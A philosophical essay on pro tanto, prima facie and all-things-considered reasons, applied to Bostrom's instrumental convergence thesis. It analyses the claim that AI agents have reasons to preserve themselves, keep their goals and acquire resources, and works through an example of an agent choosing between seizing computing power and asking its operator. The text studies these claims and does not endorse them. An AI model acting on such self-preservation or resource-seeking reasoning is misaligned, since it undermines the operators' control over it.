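# Pro tanto, prima facie and all-things-considered reasons in the instrumental convergence thesis

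## Three kinds of reason and the thesis they are applied to

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents, human or artificial, would share certain intermediate aims even if their final goals (the things they want for their own sake) were very different. These aims include staying in existence and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make paperclips would both do better with more energy and computing power, and neither would make much more progress if it were switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and much of the later argument about the dangers of advanced AI relies on it.

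People often state the thesis as the claim that almost any intelligent agent has a reason to acquire resources. This could mean that the agent has a real reason, which something else could outweigh; an apparent reason, which a closer look at its situation might show to be no reason at all; or a decisive reason, so that, given its goals, it ought to acquire resources. Moral philosophers call these pro tanto, prima facie and all-things-considered reasons, and they drew these distinctions long before anyone applied them to machines. Someone can accept the thesis in one sense and reject it in another. A forecast that machines will go after resources follows much more easily from a decisive reason than from one that could be outweighed.

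### Counting in favour and moving to act

A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, a consideration that counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister and a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, and may also be what motivates the minister to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

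The word "reason" also has a plainer use, for whatever explains an event. Nebel's *Normative Reasons as Reasons Why We Ought* illustrates all three uses with the example of a zombie attack. The attack explains why a town is empty, was a reason for the inhabitants to leave, and was the reason for which they left.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves one of the agent's goals. Philosophers disagree about when a goal gives an agent such a reason. On a desire-based view, inspired by David Hume, a fact is a reason for you to act if it helps explain why the act would get you something you want. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him to go. On a value-based view, the goal must be worth pursuing, so an agent that cares only about counting grains of sand might have no normative reason to do what counting requires.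 The convergence thesis doesn't depend on which view is right, provided that we take "reason" relative to the agent's own goals and don't infer that a goal is worth pursuing from the fact that an act serves it.

### A promise, an accident and a mistake

A *pro tanto* reason (Latin for "to that extent") is a reason that has real weight but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. Suppose that Ruth has promised to visit a friend this afternoon. Her promise counts in favour of going, and if nothing counts against it, she ought to go. On the way she comes upon a road accident where the driver needs help and nobody else is there. She ought to stop, even though she will miss the visit. Her promise still counts in favour of driving on, but the driver's injuries count for more. Because the promise still counts, it makes sense for her to ring her friend afterwards, apologise and suggest tomorrow.

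In another version of the story, Ruth sets out because she remembers promising to visit, but she only meant to offer and never did. There is no promise to outweigh, so what appeared to be a reason was not one. A *prima facie* ("at first sight") reason, in the sense most useful now, is something that appears to be a reason, or that people presume to be one, before anyone has checked. It may prove not to be a reason. It may also prove genuine, since most people remember their promises correctly. A pro tanto reason, by contrast, is a genuine reason that other reasons may still outweigh.

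Pro tanto and prima facie reasons can therefore be defeated in different ways. Only a weightier consideration can defeat Ruth's pro tanto reason to visit, and a slight inconvenience is not weighty enough. Her prima facie reason is defeated if her messages show that she never promised. In that case, if she has no other reason to visit, a slight inconvenience is enough reason to stay at home.

Ruth may still get into the car because of the imaginary promise. The promise is then her motivating reason, the consideration in light of which she acts, and nobody would call her unreasonable. Philosophers distinguish objective reasons, which are facts that a well-informed adviser would take into account, from subjective or "apparent" reasons, which are things the agent believes and which might make it reasonable to act. An adviser who had seen Ruth's messages would leave the promise out. An apparent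 reason can therefore be important for predicting what an agent will do, even when it has no bearing on what the agent objectively ought to do.

The *all-things-considered* verdict is what Ruth ought to do once she has counted every relevant consideration. It results from weighing reasons such as the promise and the accident, so it is not a further reason to weigh alongside them. A reason is decisive if it is strong enough, given all the others, that the agent ought to act on it. The driver's injuries are decisive as the story stands, but they would not be if an ambulance crew were already at work, even though the injuries would be just as bad. Before the accident, the promise was decisive. So a reason can be both pro tanto and decisive, and whether it is decisive depends on the rest of the situation as well as on the reason itself.

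Suppose instead that Ruth did promise, but only because someone threatened her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, a coerced promise may be no reason to do anything. The injured driver counts against keeping the promise, whereas the coercion stops the promise from counting at all, which philosophers call *disabling* the reason. Someone who knew about the promise but not the threat would naturally mistake it for a reason, so a prima facie reason can turn out to be a disabled one.

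### Ross, Kagan and Broome on the words

The vocabulary is harder to learn because its inventor, the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross, used "prima facie" for what philosophers now call "pro tanto". Ruth's accident is a slightly altered version of an example in his chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). Ross imagined having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then finding that he could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, by breaking the engagement. He was sure that he would be justified in breaking it. He noted that almost all moralists except Kant agree that it is sometimes right to break a promise, and he wanted to know why it is.

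Ross rejected two rival theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, may never be broken, even to relieve distress. The "ideal utilitarians" G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce good, so one should break a promise when breaking it does more good. Ross replied to them that if he could do exactly as much good by keeping his promise as by helping somebody to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to think he ought to keep it. On the utilitarian view he should be indifferent. So the promise counts independently of the good that keeping it would do. In the accident case, he thought, relieving distress is simply "more of a duty" than keeping the promise.

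He coined "prima facie duty" for this. On his definition, an act is a prima facie duty when it is of some kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it an actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ruth's stopping at the roadside tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and right because it relieves someone in distress. Whether it is her actual duty depends on all of its morally significant features.

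Ross then apologised for the phrase. It suggests a kind of duty, when he meant something related to duty in a special way, and he would have preferred a separate noun. The words "prima facie" also suggest an appearance that may turn out to be illusory, when he was speaking of "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation". His colleague H. A. Prichard had proposed "claim", but Ross rejected it, partly because a claim seems to require two people, one making it on the other, which does not fit the duty to improve one's own character. He found nothing better and kept the phrase.

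The term "prima facie" has understandably misled many readers. *Prima Facie Obligations*, by Pietroski, gives the example of Morty, who has promised to be at a station but meets a child who needs help. If we considered only the promise, Pietroski says, it would seem to us that Morty ought to be at the station. This wording makes a prima facie obligation sound like a hasty first impression. But Morty's promise remains real even though it is reasonably clear that he ought to help the child.

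Ross's own text rules the reading out in at least two places. When we break a promise to relieve someone's distress, he wrote, "we do not for a moment cease to recognize" the prima facie duty to keep it. A person who discovers that she never promised does cease to recognise it, at once. The other place concerns certainty. Ross thought that the general principles of prima facie duty are self-evident, in the way that mathematical axioms are, while our judgements about what we actually ought to do in a particular case are never more than probable opinions. If "prima facie" meant "apparent", he would have had this backwards: we would be sure of the appearances of duty and unsure of the reality only because we had not yet looked closely. His point was that close looking leaves the prima facie duties standing and still does not deliver certainty about which of them wins. (One may well doubt that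 they are self-evident. The doubt does not change what he meant.)

Dabbagh (2018), in *The Problem of Explanation and Reason-Giving Account of pro tanto Duties*, adds that someone can wrongly believe she has a prima facie duty, just as she can wrongly believe she has an actual one. The distinction between apparent and real duties is therefore independent of Ross's distinction between prima facie and actual duties.

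The case for a different term is most often credited to the moral philosopher Shelly Kagan (1989), in *The limits of morality*. He kept "prima facie" as a qualification about knowledge, for something that looks like a reason but may not be one, and used "pro tanto" for a reason with genuine weight that other considerations may outweigh. Eriksson (1991), writing in Swedish about Kagan's argument, glosses a pro tanto reason as one that is always in force. Kagan thought, for example, that people of moderate moral views should accept a pro tanto reason to promote the good. They also tend to think that nobody has to save a stranger's life when it would require a ruinous sacrifice. In Kagan's vocabulary they can say both, because a reason can be in force even when one is free not to act on it. Brad Hooker, whom Dabbagh quotes, argued similarly a few years later that "pro tanto" is the better term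 for a duty that stronger considerations can override, because it doesn't imply that the duty might be an illusion.

Saying that a reason is "always in force" is a stronger claim than saying that it can be outweighed, and it fits the coerced promise badly. One can say that the promise gave no reason in the first place, or that the relevant reason attaches only to promises freely made, but one should not say that the promise gave a reason which something else outweighed.

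Meanwhile, the discussion had shifted from duties to reasons. Ross himself sometimes spoke of reasons; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) cites a later remark of his that a promise is itself a reason for fulfilling it. In 1959 A. C. Ewing, another British moral philosopher, distinguished good reasons from conclusive ones. Dabbagh follows him in treating a pro tanto duty as supplying a good reason and an all-things-considered duty as supplying a conclusive one. But I may have a good reason to do something, such as take a painkiller, without having any duty to do it. This matters here because an agent that gathers resources to make more paperclips is not fulfilling a duty to anyone. The part of Ross's ethics that carries over to such an agent is its structure, in which a consideration can be outweighed and still count.

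John Broome (2004), in *Reasons*, made the distinction more formal. He took "ought" and "explain" as given and used them to define two senses of "a reason". A *perfect* reason for an act is "an explanation of why you ought to" do it (quoted in *Reason and Value*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A perfect reason cannot be outweighed. If there is an explanation of why Ruth ought to stop, then she ought to stop, because only what is true can be explained. Broome later renamed these "pro toto" reasons.

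An outweighed reason needs another definition, because it doesn't explain why anyone ought to do anything. Broome's definition uses what he called a weighing explanation. We explain why a pair of scales tips to the left by citing what lies in both pans, including the lighter one. Similarly, we explain why Ruth ought to stop by citing the considerations on both sides, including her promise. A pro tanto reason for an act is whatever plays the "for" role in such an explanation, whether or not the person ought to do the act.

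A perfect reason is easy to mistake for a very strong reason. Jonathan Dancy pointed out that a perfect reason might be quite complex, with parts that nobody would ordinarily call reasons (cited in Rudy Hiller 2018, *Broome on Reasons*). The full explanation of why Ruth ought to stop might mention that she is alone on the road and that the visit was unimportant, but neither fact counts in favour of stopping in the way the driver's injuries do.

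Nebel objects that Broome gives the word "reason" two normative senses where one would do. On Nebel's view, a reason to do something is just a reason why one ought to do it, and such reasons can exist even when it is false that one ought. His best example is Abraham Lincoln, who asked his Secretary of State to set out the reasons why two captured Confederate diplomats ought to be given up, and proposed to set out himself the reasons why they ought not. Lincoln can hardly have believed that they both ought and ought not to be given up. Rudy Hiller objects to how Broome explains what makes a reason normative. He thinks Broome should say that a perfect reason favours an act because it makes that act the one you ought to do. But then it is hard to see what makes an outweighed reason normative, since it does not make its act the one you ought to do. I find this objection the more troubling of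 the two, but it is an objection to Broome's definition, and nobody in the dispute denies that outweighed reasons are still reasons.

### Sufficient and decisive reasons

An act can have enough behind it without being the thing one has to do. If Ruth has promised to call on two friends on the same afternoon, and can reach only one of them, she has a *sufficient* reason to visit either and a decisive reason to visit neither. On a standard principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing sets out, an act is permissible as long as no alternative has weightier reasons behind it, and the agent is required to do it only when it is the sole permissible option. A sufficient reason secures permissibility and a decisive one secures the requirement. (Models of weighing differ over how the comparison works.)

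An agent might have sufficient reason to acquire more energy and equally good reason to get on with its task using what it has. It would then make no mistake, by the standard of its own goals, in leaving the extra energy alone. Saying that an agent "has a good reason" to acquire resources tends to hide this possibility.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom presented the convergence thesis alongside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a very intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

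The convergence thesis is supposed to help us predict what an unfamiliar agent will do, even though goals can vary so freely. In its official formulation, Bostrom claims that one can identify several instrumental values that are convergent, in the sense that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's ...", and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He takes this to imply that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

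He names five such values:

- *Self-preservation.* An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it is still around. It need not care about its survival for its own sake.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later on if it still has them later on, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument covers final goals only; a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time.
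- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better choices of means.
- *Technological perfection.* More efficient tools turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent wants.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and the like are inputs to most projects.

A convergent instrumental goal need not feel like an urge. Stephen Omohundro, whose two 2008 papers Bostrom credits as pioneering, wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems, but Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading. He noted that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals.

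Bostrom's official formulation of the thesis does not use the word "reason", though he uses it freely elsewhere in the paper. The formulation begins with a claim about what would raise an agent's chances of success and ends with a claim about what agents will probably pursue. The first claim is about what would help, so it concerns normative reasons, taken relative to the agent's goals. The second is about behaviour and therefore about what actually moves agents. The only link between the two claims is the word "implying".

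Going to see her friend would keep Ruth's promise, and someone who knew only this might well predict that she will go. But she may have forgotten the promise, so that the reason exists but does not move her. Or she may have come upon the accident, so that she sees the reason but rightly acts on a stronger one. Bostrom addresses the counterpart of forgetting in machines when he says that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental values that bear on its situation. But recognising a reason does not settle whether anything outweighs it, which depends on how reasons combine.

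## How weighing models turn reasons into a verdict

Many philosophers, like Broome, picture reasons as weights on a pair of scales. The reasons for an act go in one pan and the reasons for the alternative go in the other. The act is permissible if its pan is at least as heavy as the other, and required if its pan is heavier. Ruth is required to stop for the injured driver because the reasons for stopping are heavier.

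In *The Weight of Reasons*, Tucker asks what the weighing metaphor commits its users to. He imagines an ideal scale that starts with level pans and has no magnets pulling on them. One pan ends up lower than the other only because of what the pans hold. Similarly, if an act is permissible on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday, some reason must have become heavier or lighter relative to the others. So anyone who thinks an agent ought to acquire resources in one situation but not in another should be able to identify the reason whose weight differs.

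The scale is a model of how some standard, such as morality or an agent's own goals, yields verdicts, not of how anyone thinks. Tucker can tell without deliberating that he should not shoot a pellet gun at the noisy children in his garden, and an agent's goals can settle what it ought to do even if the agent never weighs anything. Some standards don't work like a scale. American legislators presumably weighed reasons when they set the drinking age at 21, but nobody needs to weigh reasons to find out whether a 20-year-old may legally drink.

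### Choosing among more than two options

When a choice involves more than two options, as most do, the standard rule for permissibility, introduced above, compares each option with every alternative separately. Suppose you have a job and receive two outside offers. You may stay if the reasons for staying are at least as weighty as the reasons for each offer taken individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing compares this to a tournament in which each option plays each of the others. The reasons for the two offers don't add up against staying, since you can't take both jobs, but staying is impermissible if the reasons for even one of the offers outweigh the reasons for staying.

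Whenever you spend money on yourself, you could instead give it to people in desperate poverty, and the rule permits your purchase only if it fares at least as well as giving. The philosopher Stephen White thinks the rule demands too much, because it treats you as responsible for all the suffering you could have prevented.

The rule also gives odd results if we describe the options too loosely. In a well-known puzzle, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is well qualified and has the time, so it seems that he ought to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, so it seems that he ought not to accept. One response is to apply the rule only to complete courses of action (accept and write, accept and don't write, decline) and to count "accept" as permissible only if it belongs to a permissible course. "Acquire more energy" is incomplete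 in the same way. Whether an agent ought to do it depends on what it would then do with the energy and what it would otherwise have been doing.

### Reasons to do one thing rather than another

A *contrastive* reason is one whose weight or existence depends on which alternative you compare the option with. A shop's middling prices give you a reason to go there rather than to an expensive shop, but not rather than to a cheap one. (Justin Snedegar has a similar example.) Nathaniel Sharadin has used contrastive reasons to challenge the convergence thesis, and Frances Kamm's case of the café and the child shows why weighing models seem to need them.

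You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You could save the child and be severely burned, keep your promise, or stand and watch.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the options two at a time, using illustrative weights. If saving the child only meant breaking the promise, you would have to save the child, so the entry gives the rescue a weight of 100 and the promise 25. If you had made no promise and the rescue meant severe burns, it seems that you could permissibly stand by, so the reason to stand by must weigh at least 100, and the entry sets it at 500. But when all three options are available, standing by is plainly wrong because you could at least have gone to meet your friend, even though the reason to stand by has a weight of 500 and the promise only 25.

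The puzzle goes away if the reason for standing by is contrastive. The 500 units represent the burns you avoid by standing by rather than going into the building. You would also avoid those burns by going to the café, so when the alternative is the café, the reason for standing by weighs 0 and the promise weighs 25. Standing by beats going into the building but loses to going to the café, so it is impermissible. The entry leaves open whether a plausible explanation could do without contrastive reasons, but this one is simple and gets that verdict right.

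It also implies, mistakenly, that saving the child would be wrong, because the reasons for standing by weigh 500 and the reasons for the rescue weigh only 100. Most people think the rescue is heroic. Lowering the 500 to exactly 100 would make both acts permissible, but any small addition to either side would break the tie. If the child were holding a small dog, the reasons for the rescue would be slightly stronger, and you would be required to suffer severe burns to carry it out.

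### Requiring and justifying weight

Ruth Chang's solution is to add a fourth relation to heavier, lighter and equal. Two reasons may be *on a par*, which is like a rough equality that small improvements don't disturb. If a career in philosophy and a career in law are on a par, another $100 a year for the philosopher would not make philosophy the better choice. Parity explains why the dog makes no difference, but not why you may stand by even though the rescue is better. If the rescue is better, the reasons for it are presumably weightier, and the rule then forbids standing by.

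Josh Gert's solution is to give each reason two weights. Its *justifying* weight is its power to make an act permissible. Its *requiring* weight is its power to make an act obligatory by making the alternatives impermissible. To show how much the two can differ, Tucker considers eating at a restaurant with money that could feed hungry children. He thinks eating out would be permissible even if the money could have bought five children a meal each. But it wouldn't be required even if the money could have fed only one child. So the pleasure of eating out has at least five times as much justifying weight as requiring weight.

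The rule then becomes that an act is permissible when its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative. Suppose that in the fire, the burns have 500 units of justifying weight and 5 of requiring weight, and the child's life has 100 of each. The rescue is permissible because 100 is more than 5, and standing by is permissible because 500 is more than 100. Adding a few units for the dog changes neither verdict.

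If the promise has 25 units each of justifying and requiring weight, the revised rule also handles the three-way case. Standing by is still impermissible, because compared with going to the café it has no justifying weight against the promise's 25 units of requiring weight. Going to the café is permissible, because escaping the burns and keeping the promise together have 525 units of justifying weight against the child's 100 units of requiring weight. The rescue is also permissible, because its 100 units exceed the 30 units of requiring weight behind the promise and the burns together.

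A single balance can't represent a reason that justifies more strongly than it requires. One pan rises exactly as far as the other falls, so a reason that pushes hard towards making an act permissible must push just as hard towards making the alternative impermissible. Tucker's *Weighing Reasons Against* (2021) therefore uses two scales. The first, for permission, compares the justifying weight for an act with the requiring weight for its alternative. The second, for what Tucker calls commitment, compares the requiring weight for the act with the justifying weight for its alternative. An act is permissible if it passes the first test and required only if it passes both. In Tucker's example, a soldier called Liv can save five comrades by throwing herself on a grenade. Their lives have 500 units of both weights, whereas her own life has 1,000 units of justifying weight and no requiring weight.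 Jumping passes the first test by 500 to 0 but fails the second by 500 to 1,000, so it is permissible but not required.

Sergio Tenenbaum objects that reasons of this sort would let agents switch between options arbitrarily. Others, including Snedegar, point out that the two weights determine which acts are permissible but not which permissible act is best. Tucker accepts the second point and adds a third quantity, "commending" weight, to rank the permissible options. The resulting model is complicated, and he grants that some people can do without it. Someone who thinks that morality, or rationality, always demands the best available option can treat justifying and requiring weight as the same thing.

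### Conditions, modifiers and exclusions

Before anyone can weigh a consideration, *conditions* must settle whether it is a reason, and *modifiers* must settle how much it weighs. The coercion that stopped Ruth's promise from counting was a disabler, a condition that prevents a consideration from being a reason. Conditions that allow a consideration to be a reason are called enablers. On one view, sentience is an enabler, so benefits to beavers count as reasons but benefits to bacteria don't. Modifiers affect how much someone's need for help weighs, which is more if you are the only person around and less if the trouble is his own fault. The ambulance crew in Ruth's story would also be a modifier.

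Jonathan Dancy has used examples like these to argue for *holism*, the view that a fact can be a strong reason for an act in one context, a weak one in another, and no reason or even a reason against it in a third. That somebody enjoys something is normally a reason to help them do it, but perhaps not if they enjoy humiliating people. The opposing view, *atomism*, is that a fact that counts in favor of an act in one context counts equally in favor of it in every other. Holism has become the more popular view since the early 2000s. If holism is right, showing that resources give an agent a reason in a typical situation doesn't establish that they do in every situation.

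An agent may behave the same way whether its reason is outweighed or disabled. We can tell which by imagining the opposing reasons removed. If Ruth had not come upon the accident, a genuine promise would have been reason enough for her to continue to her friend's house, but a coerced promise would not.

*Exclusionary* reasons, which Joseph Raz introduced, are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner that you will spend your bonus with only your daughter's good in mind, and then see an espresso machine that you would very much enjoy. Unlike a condition or a modifier, the promise doesn't change whether your enjoyment is a reason to buy the machine or how weighty that reason is, but it gives you a reason not to act on it. If your daughter is already so happy that nothing you could buy would do much for her, the balance of reasons strongly favours the machine,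 but you may still have to spend the money on her.

Raz welcomed the result that one ought sometimes to act against the balance of reasons, while several critics have taken it as evidence against his view. Daniel Whiting objects instead that reasons not to act for a particular reason are not genuine reasons. He argues that one can refrain for a reason from buying the machine, but not from buying it for the enjoyment. Sophie Keeling replies that we have enough control over the reasons we act on to do this. The dispute is unresolved, but it shows that a theory of how an agent ought to act may need more than a list of weights.

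### Reasons as defaults

One can also drop the weights and keep only an order of priority. John Horty did this in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and in a 2012 book of the same title, using default logic, a formal system that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A *default* is a rule such as "if something is a bird, conclude that it can fly". The fact that Tweety is a bird is then a reason to conclude that it can fly, and the conclusion stands unless something defeats the reason.

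In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) distinguish two ways to defeat a default. The default that birds fly supports the conclusion that Tweety, a bird, can fly. If Tweety is a penguin, a second default supports the opposite conclusion, and it *rebuts* the first because it is more specific and so takes priority. Now suppose you believe Tweety is a bird only because Eric told you so, and then learn that Eric is unreliable. This gives you no reason to think Tweety isn't a bird, but it *undercuts* Eric's word, which no longer counts as a reason to think Tweety is one. Undercutting is much the same as disabling. If the person who called Eric unreliable turns out to be unreliable herself, his word counts again.

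A set of defaults may contain several conflicts at once. According to a review of *Reasons as Defaults*, the logic is used to find an "extension", a set of conclusions that follows as many of the defaults as it consistently can and contains nothing that the defaults and ordinary logic don't support. "If an agent has a goal, conclude that it has reason to acquire resources" has the form of a default, and someone could accept it as one while expecting exceptions.

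Nair and Horty think that the weighing model fails in complicated cases. You need to weigh two acts against each other only if you can't do both, and you may first have to work out that you can't, for instance by considering the available transport. Some reasons may also be impossible to compare. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who felt that he ought to join the Free French and also that he ought to stay at home with his mother. A priority ordering can leave two such reasons unranked, but it is hard to make sense of two weights that are unequal when neither is heavier. People can also argue about the priorities themselves, as when lawyers give reasons why one consideration should take precedence over another.

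Weights work better than a bare ranking when several reasons support the same act. Max doesn't want to travel to a distant relative's wedding, and seeing his aunt Olive would not be enough to change his mind. Neither would seeing his aunt Petunia. But both aunts will be there, and together they make the trip worthwhile. On a weighing model, this is because the combined weight of the two reasons exceeds that of the inconvenience. A ranking that places the inconvenience above each aunt doesn't settle whether it also ranks above both together. One can add "seeing both aunts" as a further reason with a higher rank, but then one has to explain where the rank came from.

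Adding up the strengths of reasons does not always work either. Two symptoms may each be a reason to prescribe a drug, but together indicate a different disease that the drug does not treat. In *“Adding Up” Reasons*, Nair uses the tools probability theory already has for measuring and combining evidence to study how the strengths of reasons combine. He concludes that theories that analyse reasons in other terms can use these tools both to represent the strength of a reason and to combine several reasons. For theories that treat reasons as basic, he claims success on one of these tasks and is optimistic about the other.

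### Doubts about weight

John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor think that reasons are too unlike physical objects for talk of weight to be much help. If you like red things, the fact that a shirt is red is a reason to buy it, and so is the fact that it is bright red, but their combined weight is not the sum of their separate weights. Tucker replies that physical weights don't add up in such cases either. A phone and its processor together weigh only what the phone weighs, because the processor is inside the phone.

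Heat and rain are a harder case. Each is a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, since rain makes the heat easier to bear. The usual reply is that neither is a *fundamental* reason. On this view, heat and rain count against the run only because they would make it miserable, so we should weigh how miserable it would be. Tucker therefore claims only that fundamental reasons add up, provided that they don't overlap and that conditions and modifiers stay fixed.

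The same restriction applies to instrumental reasons, which Fogal and Risberg's article *The Weight of Reasons* (not Tucker's book of the same title) describes as a paradigm of reasons that derive from others. Suppose that more energy would let an agent run more computers, which would improve its chance of proving a theorem. The agent has one reason to get the energy, the better chance of a proof. Counting the energy and the computers as further reasons would be double counting, like adding the weight of a phone's processor to the weight of the phone. The same goes for Bostrom's list of convergent values. Survival, resources and better reasoning may all help with a single goal, but one can't find out how much they matter together by adding up how much each would matter alone.

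Other philosophers deny that reasons have weights at all. Scanlon argues that no single property, such as how much pleasure or value an act would produce, could fix the weight of reasons in every case. He defines outweighing in terms of sufficient reasons instead: the unhealthiness of soda outweighs its tastiness if the unhealthiness is a sufficient reason not to drink it, the tastiness is not a sufficient reason to drink it, and the tastiness would have been sufficient had soda not been unhealthy. Fogal and Risberg think this reverses the explanation, since the tastiness would have been sufficient because of how much it weighs. They add that different things might determine weight in different cases. Scanlon's worry has less force for an agent with one goal, because an act's effect on that goal is a plausible candidate for the property that fixes the weight of the agent's reasons.

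Fogal and Risberg also speak of weight, which they define as the amount of support a reason provides. They prefer "support" as the basic notion because a weight always belongs to some reason, whereas there might be support for an act that no particular fact supplies. If some acts are permissible by default, they say, Tucker has to find default reasons that make them so, and it is hard to think of any. Tucker thinks little depends on which of the usual metaphors one chooses. The weight of an object in a pan just is the downward force it exerts there, and when he redraws his model with forces pushing on particles, he arrives at the same two contests. This answers the suggestion that "force" would lead to a different result, but it doesn't identify the default reasons that Fogal and Risberg say he needs.

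Michael Titelbaum's doubt about weighing is based on decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. The theory recommends the act with the greatest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Textbooks can present the theory without mentioning reasons, as Nair and Horty also observe. According to Tucker, Titelbaum infers that if decision theory is true, talk of weighing reasons is questionable.

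### Expected utility as weighing

Tucker replies that decision theory is a perfect example of weighing. One can weigh the expected utilities themselves or, as he thinks is probably better, weigh the possible benefits and harms and treat their improbability as a modifier that makes them lighter. Either way, an act is permissible when the total weight for it is at least as great as that for the alternative.

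An agent with a single goal can have competing reasons in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a crude form of utilitarianism on which only pleasure matters. Jenny can take one guest to a party, and the pleasure Joe would get from going competes with the pleasure Jack would get. For an agent that cares about one thing, the considerations to weigh are the different effects an act might have on that thing.

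For example, an agent's only goal might be to deliver a report. Delivery is worth 1 to it and failure is worth 0, so the expected utility of an act is the probability that the agent delivers the report. If the agent starts work now, that probability is 0.90. With extra computing power it would be 0.97, but a failed attempt to get the computing power would use up time and lower the probability to 0.40.

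Suppose 20% of such attempts fail. If the agent tries for the computing power first, its chance of delivering the report is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.856. That is less than 0.90, so the agent ought to start work now. If only 5% of attempts fail, the chance is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.9415, so the agent ought to try for the computing power first.

We can weigh the reasons by measuring gains and losses from the 0.90 the agent already has. The possible gain of 0.07, multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds, weighs in favour of trying, and the possible loss of 0.50, multiplied by the probability that it fails, weighs against.

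| Attempts that fail | Weight for trying first | Weight against trying first | Chance of delivery after trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.856 |
| 12.3% | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.0665 | 0.025 | 0.9415 |

If *f* is the proportion of attempts that fail, the chance of delivery after trying is 0.97 − 0.57*f*. The verdict flips when this equals 0.90, which happens when *f* is 0.07 ÷ 0.57, or about 12.3%. Down the table, the weight in favour of trying barely changes, while the weight against falls by three quarters. Matthew Bedke, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2017), has proposed a probability-raising account of means and of the weight of reasons to take them.

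When 20% of attempts fail, the agent ought to leave the computing power alone, but it still has a reason to get it. If a failed attempt did no harm, so that the agent could still start work with a 0.90 chance of delivering the report, trying first would give a 0.956 chance, and the same reason would be enough to make trying the right choice. Now suppose that the report is already written and only has to be sent, so that extra computing power would leave the chance of delivery at 0.90. The agent would then have no reason to try, and even a small risk of harm from a failed attempt would be enough reason not to. An observer who saw only that the agent left the computing power alone could not tell whether its reason to get it was outweighed or it had no such reason.

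The verdict also depends on the other options. Suppose that the agent can ask its operator for the computing power, that the operator agrees half the time, and that a refusal leaves the agent no worse off. Asking gives 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 0.935. If 8% of attempts to get the power without asking fail, such an attempt gives about 0.924. That is better than starting work now but worse than asking, so the attempt is impermissible by the standard of the agent's goal. The prospect of extra computing power is a much weaker reason to choose the attempt over asking than to choose it over starting work, because asking may bring the same power. An agent that also cared about its operator's wishes would have further reasons to weigh.

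Expected utility theory leaves little room for optional choices because it requires an agent to take the best option available. It therefore doesn't need separate justifying and requiring weights. If the agent's only options are to start now or try first, it may do either when the failure rate makes their expected utilities exactly equal. At a failure rate of 12.2% it must try first, and at 12.4% it must start now. An agent that needed only a good enough chance of delivery, say 0.85, could do either even if 20% of attempts failed.

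## First reading: a real reason that can be outweighed

On the most modest reading, the convergence thesis is only that an agent with almost any final goal has a pro tanto reason to stay in existence and another to acquire resources. These reasons are genuine, but an agent could have them and never act on them because something else always mattered more.

### Reasons of limited strength in Bostrom's paper

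Bostrom writes that if an agent's goal extends into the future, the usefulness of surviving "creates an instrumental reason" for it to try to survive. He claims that under a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents with no intrinsic concern for their survival would care about it "to some degree".

"To some degree" limits the weight of the reason, whereas "a fairly wide range of conditions" limits how often agents have it. Most hedges in statements of the thesis, such as "almost any goal" and "many situations", also limit how often agents have the reason, so someone could accept them all and still think the reason is overwhelming wherever it exists. Bostrom's remarks about costs and competing considerations are better evidence for the pro tanto reading.

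Bostrom thinks that an agent's reason to keep its present final goals is in a sense more fundamental than its reason to survive, because software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to last. Yet he lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. An agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, to get deals it would otherwise miss. It might also change its goals because others have preferences about them, because it wants to be a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or because storing part of its goals would take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

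The agent that makes itself trustworthy will keep its word even when breaking it would serve its old goals better. Losing that option is a reason against the change, and it still counts even though the deals the agent can now make outweigh it. Ruth's promise counted in the same way when she stopped at the accident.

Bostrom explicitly mentions "countervailing reasons" against cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning helps with most goals, but acquiring it takes time and effort, and an agent may prefer to have less of it. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

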